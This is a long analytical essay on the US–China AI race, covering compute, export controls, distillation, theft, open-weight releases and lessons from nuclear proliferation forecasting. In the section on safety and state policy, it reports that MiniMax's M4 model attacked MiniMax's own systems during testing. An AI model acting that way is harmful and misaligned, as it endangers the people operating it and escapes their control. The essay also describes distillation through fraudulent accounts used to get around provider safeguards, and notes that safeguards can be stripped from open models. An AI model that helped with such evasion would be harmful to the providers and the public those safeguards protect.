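King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* puts US private investment in AI at about 12 times China's. That figure leaves out much of the Chinese state's money, including a fund of about $138 billion that also pays for semiconductors and quantum computing. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

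Spending predicts computing capacity less well in China than in the United States, because a Chinese company with plenty of cash may still be unable to buy the chips it wants. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and regain its old pace in 2028, and attributes the slowdown to US controls. A rise in Alibaba's budget would therefore have been weak evidence of new capacity.

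### Rented chips and the delays of November 2026

The largest unknown is how much computing capacity China rents. Researchers have a fair idea of how many chips China owns, but cloud companies do not publish how much capacity their Chinese customers use, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US chips in overseas data centres.

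A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, described the consequences. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter blamed partly on US companies' improving safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected a gap of 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

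The rule was a week old, so it cannot have caused Z.ai to miss its November date. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which had not happened. All the sources were anonymous, and Chinese developers might find it convenient to blame Washington when talking to investors. But a company that wants customers has little reason to reveal that its next model is late.

The rental market offers some independent evidence. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for US clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19. New supply or nervous investors could also have lowered the price.

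The interval between flagship releases is a useful indicator because anyone can measure it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, so its usual six-month interval would put the successor in mid-January 2027, and a doubled interval would put it in July. A model that is five months behind the frontier at release would be 11 months behind just before its successor arrives if the interval is six months, and 17 months behind if it is 12. However, other Chinese companies release models in between, so the figure to record for the leadership question is the longest period in which no Chinese developer improves on the best Chinese score.

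A late model can have several causes besides a shortage of chips:

- A training run failed, or the developer paused it. Parrack notes that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months, with no export controls in its way.
- The model is bigger. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.
- An interim model took its place. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says its design matches models of two to three trillion parameters.
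- Engineers are moving to unfamiliar chips, as at DeepSeek. This slows one release but could make the next less dependent on imports.
- The model is finished, but the developer is keeping it private or waiting for a rival's launch.

Delays at several Chinese companies but not at American ones would rule out most of these. Tencent has also said its next model will be late. But Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot do not provide three independent signs, because they all face the same US restrictions.

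If no Chinese developer sets a new national best between now and the end of April 2027, that would be more informative than most of the chip data. The invented starting probabilities used earlier were 30% for a widening lead, 50% for a steady lag and 20% for convergence. If the chance of seeing no new best was 50% under a widening lead, 20% under a steady lag and 10% under convergence, the revised probabilities would be 56%, 37% and 7%.

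The next table gives rough expectations for each sign during 2027. The numbers are working thresholds.

| Sign | Widening lead | Steady lag | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of new AI computing power | Under 7% | 7 to 15% | Over 15% |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Falls towards 1% | 2 to 5% | Over 8%, using Chinese memory |
| H200s in Hong Kong | Stay there | Enter in small lots | Most enter, and new orders follow |
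| Smuggling | Known routes close and none replace them | Continues at a similar rate | Grows despite enforcement |
| Rented capacity abroad | Chinese customers leave | Licences replace part of it | Hosts beyond US control replace all of it |
| Capital spending | Chinese firms cut budgets for want of chips | Grows about as fast as in the US | Grows faster, and the chips arrive |
| Longest wait for a new Chinese best | Over 9 months | 3 to 9 months | Under 3 months |

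### How efficiency changes the forecast

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues measured this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by separating the effect of more computation from that of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

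Greater compute efficiency helps both followers and the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that it has two effects at once. The *access effect* lowers the cost of reaching an existing level of capability, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* raises the level that every developer, including the leader, can reach with a fixed budget.

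Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of 36, 6 and 1 units of computation, and capability X requires 36 units today. Efficiency improves sixfold a year for all of them.

| | Cost of X | Who can train X | Leader's budget, in today's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 36 | Leader | 36 |
| After 1 year | 6 | Leader and second developer | 216 |
| After 2 years | 1 | All three | 1,296 |

A given capability spreads to every developer, but the second developer always gets it one year after the leader, and the smallest always two years after. Shared efficiency gains therefore broaden access to old capabilities without narrowing the leader's advantage. The lead shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Such a ceiling may be one reason Chinese models appear to match American ones in competition mathematics.

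The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the lag. Let R be the leader's advantage in training computation, g the yearly gain in efficiency and h the yearly growth of the follower's own computation. The follower matches the leader after t years, when (g × h)ᵗ = R, so:

t = log R ÷ log (g × h)

With Parrack's values of 3.5 for R, 6 for g and 2.5 for h, the lag is 5.6 months. This is within the range of published measurements, although the formula leaves out distillation and assumes equal access to good methods. A lag above 12 months would require an advantage of more than 15 to 1, and convergence would require an advantage below about 2.5 to 1.

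Suppose the November rule and its enforcement completely froze the computation available to Chinese developers, while American computation continued to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. The lag would be about 10 months by the end of 2027, so the answer on the closing date would still be "steady lag". It would change to "widening lead" in 2028. Officials who expect the rule to affect test scores quickly will probably be disappointed, and might wrongly conclude that it has failed.

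The formula is sensitive to g, and estimates of g vary widely. Earlier work covering 2012 to 2023 found a yearly gain of about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, based on how much less training compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A commenter on the paper objects that most of that result comes from a few models that used compute inefficiently, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and so were easy to match with much less.

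The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a follower only has to match the models that leaders actually built, even if those models were wasteful. If g is 16 instead of 6 and the other numbers stay the same, the lag falls from 5.6 months to about 4.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more reason to doubt their estimates of R. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability and that public estimates of the company's training computation have usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement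 learning, the later stage of training, and worries that treaties based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss such models. A commenter replied that "most" means the largest models could have used more.

An H100 or H200 can sustain very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. A company with 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, and several Chinese companies reportedly have that many H200s. China's whole stock of chips could do it in under two days. Chip totals are therefore a poor guide to whether China can carry out one large training run. They matter more for the many experiments before it and for serving customers afterwards. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

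Pilz and colleagues also warn that efficiency gains may not be shared. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If American methods stay secret, g is higher for the leader than for the follower, and the lag grows even when chip shares stay the same. A Chinese paper that independently describes a method US laboratories already used would be evidence against this.

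### AI that speeds up AI research

Secret gains would matter most if AI produced them. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a developer with the best models and the most chips could run more automated researchers, whose discoveries would make its chips even more productive. Parrack guesses that a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power might make research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that held for a year and nothing leaked, the follower would make only about 6.3 months' worth of the leader's progress, and a six-month lag would grow to nearly 12 months.

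The 2026 measurements show no such growth. The speed-up may be smaller than assumed or too recent to appear, or copying may cancel it out. An observer can follow a few published measures to catch the change early.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, two of which bear on leadership: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the planned access for outside evaluators would make the series much more useful. A rising share also does not prove that progress is faster, since AI might be taking over work that wasn't limiting progress. The evidence would be stronger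 if the share of computing power spent on research rose at the same time.

A second measure is pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss history on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of the company's best public model. These dates help correct the measured lag for release delays, though some internal models may never have been intended for release. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot to recent progress.

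Faster improvement in public scores is weaker evidence. The best score on Epoch AI's general index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers soon adopted too. By contrast, if automated research were widening the US lead, US developers would produce new internal models at shorter intervals, while Chinese developers would take longer to beat their own best score.

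## Distillation, theft and open release as routes of spread

A developer that is short of chips can still catch up by training on the outputs of the leading developer's model (distillation), stealing its parameters, hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers, or downloading a published model. Distillation and theft benefit only the follower until it publishes the resulting model, while an open release gives everyone access at once.

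| Route | Trace | Who can see it | Expected under broad access | Expected under restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Thousands of coordinated accounts asking similar questions | The developer of the copied model | Strong models stay on general sale, and copiers publish theirs | Only vetted customers get the best models, or copiers keep theirs private |
| Theft | Odd logins, large file transfers | The victim and perhaps its government | Stolen parameters turn up online | The thief uses them in secret |
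| Research and staff moves | Papers, job changes | Anyone | Laboratories describe methods in usable detail | Papers become vague or stop |
| Open release | Files on a download site | Anyone | Flagship models appear within weeks of launch | Only small or old models appear |

Outsiders can check papers and open releases themselves, but they depend on the victims for information about distillation and theft. Victims choose what to disclose and often want something from the government they report to.

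### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own "student" model on them. The developer pays for each answer once and can train on it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives a small example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

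The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts.

Distillation helps a follower catch up with the leader more than overtake it, because the teacher model's answers contain only what the teacher can already do. When developers trained Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek's R1, the largest student scored 73% on a mathematics competition, against 80% for R1 itself, and the smallest scored 29%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports these scores, concludes that only new methods or better data give a follower a chance to pass the leader. A student can still surpass its teacher if its developer adds enough reinforcement learning, but that takes chips, engineers and time, during which the leader keeps improving.

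### What US laboratories and Chinese documents disclose

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

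A single distillation request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, looks harmless. The pattern appears when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

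Outsiders cannot check these attributions because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, supports export controls, and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls. Its counts deserve more trust than its conclusions about causes, particularly because other companies saw some of the same actors on their services.

But the counts are a poor guide to who is ahead. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Z.ai was not on the list, yet that month *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) described the company's GLM-5 as the leading open-weight model from China.

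*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, was saying the company closed millions of accounts a week for helping distillation. These closures could reflect more copying, better detection, or resellers opening accounts they expect to lose.

The Reuters review, which does not depend on American companies' logs, found that Chinese firms were developing software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce examples in languages other than Chinese, and a team that included the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but its documents contain no instruction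 to copy American models.

These records show that the practice is widespread. They provide less evidence about the strongest Chinese models, because the published examples mostly involve smaller student models and use teacher models that were no longer at the frontier by 2026. A laboratory secretly copying a current model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

### How much of the gap does copying explain?

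Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

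Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. It weakly suggests that distillation can cut the computation needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also requires only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

The dispute is partly about how much computing power Chinese developers have. The earlier lag formula for chips combined efficiency gains and growth in computation into a factor of 15 a year. Dividing the American advantage by the saving from copying gives the following.

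| US advantage in training computation | Lag without copying | Saving needed to bring the lag down to 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 5.6 months | None |
| 10 to 1 | 10.2 months | 2.6-fold |
| 30 to 1 | 15.1 months | 7.7-fold |

If the advantage is only 3.5 to 1, distillation isn't needed to explain a six-month lag. Chhabra's figure of 12 to 18 months implies an advantage of at least 15 to 1. That is possible for the smaller Chinese companies, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But it is much higher than the estimates for a leading Chinese developer. Epoch AI's "several times" fits the middle row best. In that case, copying saves about four months, which is enough to move the answer on leadership from near the top of the steady-lag range to near the bottom. Published research and staff moves would account for some of that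 saving.

The most specific accusation came from Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, who said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's uneven test results support him. Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so anyone copying its models would collect few examples of that skill.

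There are two difficulties with this. First, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale, which is long enough to collect answers and influence the last stage of training, but not to build the model. Second, the weak hacking scores could mean only that Moonshot had not trained for hacking. Four weeks after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on the same exploit test, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. Both GLM models share one base, and the improvement came from further training that included practice on cyber tasks.

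Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in February that distillation probably explained much of how open models keep up, but that reinforcement learning was making it less relevant. By July, *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, in his newsletter Interconnects, said distillation had contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

American companies are now restricting their best models, which provides a rough test of how much copying matters. Chinese developers should fall behind on the withheld skills within one or two releases if copying matters most, and keep roughly the same distance if it matters little. One insider attributed the delay of GLM-5.5 to improved American safeguards against distillation, which suggests that copying matters, but the limits on rented chips arrived in the same month, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

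### Theft and insiders

A model's parameters are a set of files. The full version of GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), which a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in under three and a half hours. A thief who copies such files does not need to train the model, and the owner still has the originals.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the parameters of a frontier model, but there are confirmed cases of leaks and trade-secret theft. In 2023 someone posted the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about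 the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese firms.

A lack of public reports of theft is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The victim may not notice, a company that does notice may stay quiet to protect its reputation, and a government may keep the matter secret to protect its sources. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a theft happened this year, and that the public would have heard about one theft in ten by now. Hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 9.1%.

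An outsider is more likely to notice the effects of a theft than the theft itself. A model that suddenly matches a rival in every skill, including those the rival's filters block, would point to theft more than to distillation, especially if its developer lacked the chips to train it. The developer might hide the theft by using the stolen model only inside its own laboratory, where no download or test score would reveal it.

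### Published research and staff moves

Ideas can spread without anyone breaking a rule. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using a fraction of its computation. Much of the help comes from knowing that a method works, because rivals can then put resources into it with more confidence.

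Epoch AI doubts that this traffic favours followers much. Leaders also read followers' papers and have more money for staff. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, and they would need fewer experiments if they could simply adopt American methods.

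Lambert thinks China has an advantage because its laboratories publish their methods and build on each other's models, while Californian engineers pass on secrets in private conversation. An observer could track this openness by checking whether new Chinese papers still give enough detail for a competitor to repeat the work. Individual job moves are a much weaker indicator because people move in both directions all the time.

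### Who publishes parameters

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have released the parameters of their main models, and OpenAI released those of a small model in August 2025. Other companies have changed their policies, sometimes twice. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay arguing that open models were the way forward for Meta. By April 2026, reports had said that Meta's next model would be closed, and then that open versions would "eventually" follow. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases.

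The clearest recent test came on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

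Z.ai published the files on 28 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it still says that the cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected". Cornelißen notes that outsiders cannot tell what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai accepted that it could no longer control how people modify or use the model, and AISI had already warned that users can often remove an open model's safeguards.

For those two weeks, an observer would have seen a leading Chinese developer selling a model without publishing it. This is the indicator of restricted access suggested in the discussion of Pearl Harbor, but here it was a false alarm. A longer delay would have been stronger evidence of restricted access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week delay has a 30% chance of occurring under broad access and a 60% chance under restricted access, while a three-month delay has a 3% chance under broad access and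 a 50% chance under restricted access. An observer who starts with a 20% probability of restricted access should raise it to 33% after a two-week delay and to 81% after a three-month delay.

### Safety, commerce or state policy

The reason for a delay matters because it affects how long the delay will last and whether other companies will also delay. GLM-5.3 shows how hard that reason is to establish. The safety explanation fits the test scores and the early access for security partners, but announcing that a model is almost too dangerous to publish is also good advertising. Z.ai's licence also has a commercial side. Any group with over $10 billion in annual revenue must pass Z.ai's security review before offering the model as a service, and this includes the big cloud companies that could undercut Z.ai's own service.

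Beijing had its own reasons to want a delay. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open models. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the speech also demanded security and "controllability", and argues that the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

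In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the rules would apply when a company transfers the technology itself, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections. China could therefore end broad access to the technology while its companies kept selling worldwide. An observer who checked only whether foreigners can use Chinese models would miss the change.

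So far the rules have screened open releases rather than banned them. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said the two companies had completed the registration for releasing models openly, and that companies could continue business "as usual". MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that its next releases will be open, since a listed company has reason to be careful in such notices.

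The three motives should produce different behaviour:

| Motive | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Hold back the most dangerous model or skill, keep publishing weaker models, let vetted outsiders test it, and name a date or condition for release |
| Commerce | Sell access to anyone who pays, keep every flagship private, and use licences to keep out competitors |
| State policy | Stop at about the same time as other Chinese companies, while domestic customers still receive the files |

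Safety concerns and state policy can both shape a release. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a December 2026 report in the state-affiliated Global Times, described MiniMax's new M4 model. The company said M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems during testing. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release and offered them only to approved research institutions in China. The test results suggest a safety motive, and the choice of recipients suggests state policy. DeepSeek also published stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. If other developers copy MiniMax, a model could be available to download without the capabilities that matter, so observers should test what the published files can do as well as record their release.

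### What it costs to run a model

A model's parameters are of little use to someone who can't afford to run the model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a graduate-level science test in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. Its later work on open models doesn't update this estimate.

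The best open models have become much too large for gaming cards. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Its most compressed version is noticeably worse than the original and still takes up 217 gigabytes, while a gaming card of the kind Epoch AI considered has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000. A hobbyist can still run a good small model at home, but running the strongest open model requires buying or renting expensive equipment.

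Renting is often cheap. AISI compared the prices of models in its cyber tests:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same attempt | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

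With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with V4 Pro. Cost per success is a more useful measure than cost per attempt, and equals the price of an attempt divided by its chance of working. A model that costs $70 per attempt and succeeds seven times in ten costs $100 per success, the same as one that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in ten. But extra attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, and V4 Pro got less far in the network attack than the other models in the price comparison. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

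Cost also determines how many people can use a capability. One that costs $10 million to use is open to states and large companies, one that costs $10,000 to most criminal gangs, and one that costs $100 to almost anyone. Kembery (2024) made this point about training in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, arguing that governments could supervise AI through its giant computing clusters only as long as few organisations could afford to build dangerous models. The price of running a model at a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If that rate continued, the Firefox exploits that cost GLM-5.3 about $1,000 each in October 2026 would cost under $100 by late 2028.

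Cornelißen fairly objects that anyone with the hardware for GLM-5.3 could already afford a $20 subscription to a closed model, so publishing GLM-5.3 lowers the cost barrier less than the headlines suggest. Publication does free attackers from the provider's filters and account bans, but it frees defenders from them too. The model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated a breach with GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help.

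### Possession and use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes inventing a technology from using it throughout an economy. He argues that Britain and later the United States rose because they spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, across many industries, and that broad training of ordinary engineers mattered more than dominance in the newest sector. If he is right, a country whose models are six months behind could still gain more from AI than the leader, and a country with excellent models could gain little from them.

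Measures of use are much rougher than measures of capability. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month, but one company's servers may download the same files many times, and some people who download a model never run it. Lambert considers such counts very noisy, although they correlate strongly with other measures when comparing Chinese and American models. He also finds that a few successful models get nearly all the adoption and that many companies install one and never replace it. People may therefore have a new model within a day of its release but not change which models they use until much later.

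Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this overstates their share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude get it elsewhere. Price seems to be the main attraction, though the evidence for this is two business executives' impressions rather than surveys. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says use of open models surged in the second quarter of 2026 because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief says in the same article that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

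Ding's argument applies better to economic power than to cyber attack. A country needs millions of competent users before AI raises its productivity, but a single capable group can do serious damage with one downloaded model. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Cyber defenders should therefore start preparing when a dangerous model becomes downloadable, regardless of how widely it has been adopted. An economic ministry would learn more from how many firms still use the model a year later.

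## Past warnings about spreading technology, from nuclear programmes to DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Since 1945, governments have been forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and researchers have scored many of those forecasts. The record for AI is much shorter, but two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, surprised enough people to serve as tests.

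A surprise can have four causes: there was no sign to see, nobody collected the sign that existed, analysts misread it, or analysts read it correctly and those in charge ignored them. False alarms also need counting, because counting only missed dangers would favour a forecaster who predicts every danger.

### The nuclear record

At the end of the Second World War, Americans disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. Leslie Groves, who directed the project that built the American bomb, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the answer was "never". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

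The historian Vince Houghton blames the 1949 failure on the way the United States organised its nuclear intelligence. As Jackson summarises the argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, the wartime effort to follow Germany's bomb project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while nobody had the same control over the later effort against the Soviet Union. On this account, the failure was mainly one of collection. But Groves's forecast counts against this theory, because it was much worse than the agencies' estimate and might have become the official one if he had stayed in charge.

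*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scores close to 200 US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. It counts both false alarms and misses. An assessment is correct if it gave better than even odds to something that then happened, or worse than even odds to something that did not. The time limit was usually ten years. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

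| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| "This country will seek weapons": correct | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| "This country will not": correct | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |
| Share of all assessments that were correct | 49% | 87% |

In the 1950s analysts repeatedly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons, but they mostly stopped expecting this in the 1960s. When they were certain in 1957–58, they were right 6 times out of 14. For countries that were priority targets for intelligence, their Brier score was 0.52, worse than the 0.24 they would have scored by quoting the base rate each time. By 1960–66 that score had fallen to 0.07.

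The study attributes the improvement in accuracy to learning from early failures, and it rules out several other explanations fairly well. Accuracy had already improved by 1960, before President Kennedy made the subject a priority, and the first spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those on which estimates improved. However, few of the ten-year limits set in 1957 can have expired by 1960, so analysts must have learned from early signs that they were wrong rather than from final results. There were also fewer independent tests than the total suggests, since West Germany and Japan account for 20 assessments each. Another 54 assessments were too vague to score because they said only that a country "could" or "might" do something.

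Other researchers have found a different balance of errors. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, finds that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, but that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He examines how accurately agencies tracked nuclear programmes, including their technical progress, whereas the table above covers intentions. Agencies could overestimate how many countries wanted a bomb and still underestimate how quickly the determined ones were progressing. An AI analyst could make the same two mistakes by expecting too many countries to reach the frontier while underestimating China.

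The most famous forecast of the period came from Kennedy, who warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Kennedy's warning is hard to call simply a false alarm, because fear of such a world helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

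US intelligence gave no warning before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. This was partly a failure of collection. American satellites had detected preparations for a test in 1995, and US diplomats had shown the Indians evidence of it, which taught them what to hide next time. But American officials also misread public evidence when they discounted a promise of nuclear weapons in the manifesto of the party that won India's 1998 election.

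In Iraq, international inspectors largely missed an extensive weapons programme before 1991, which again was a failure of collection. In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but nobody found a revived programme after the invasion. They based this judgement partly on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The agencies probably needed less evidence to believe in a second programme because they had missed the first.

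Sometimes intelligence agencies cannot find out what a government will do because the government has not yet decided. The appendix quotes the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, who says that for years nobody, including the Indian government, could tell whether India would build a bomb.

North Korea is the closest example of a warning that officials read but did not use. Bollfrass points out that agencies failed to predict particular missile tests but had said for decades that North Korea would be able to hit the US mainland by about 2018. Policymakers had no good way to stop it from gaining that ability.

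### Nuclear signs and their AI counterparts

| Nuclear sign | How useful it was | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that make bomb material | Good: they are large, and some give off detectable traces | Data centres | Partly: they reveal the means to train models, but a copied model needs no training |
| Assembling the weapon | Poor: a small laboratory is enough | Fine-tuning a downloaded model | The AI version is even harder to see |
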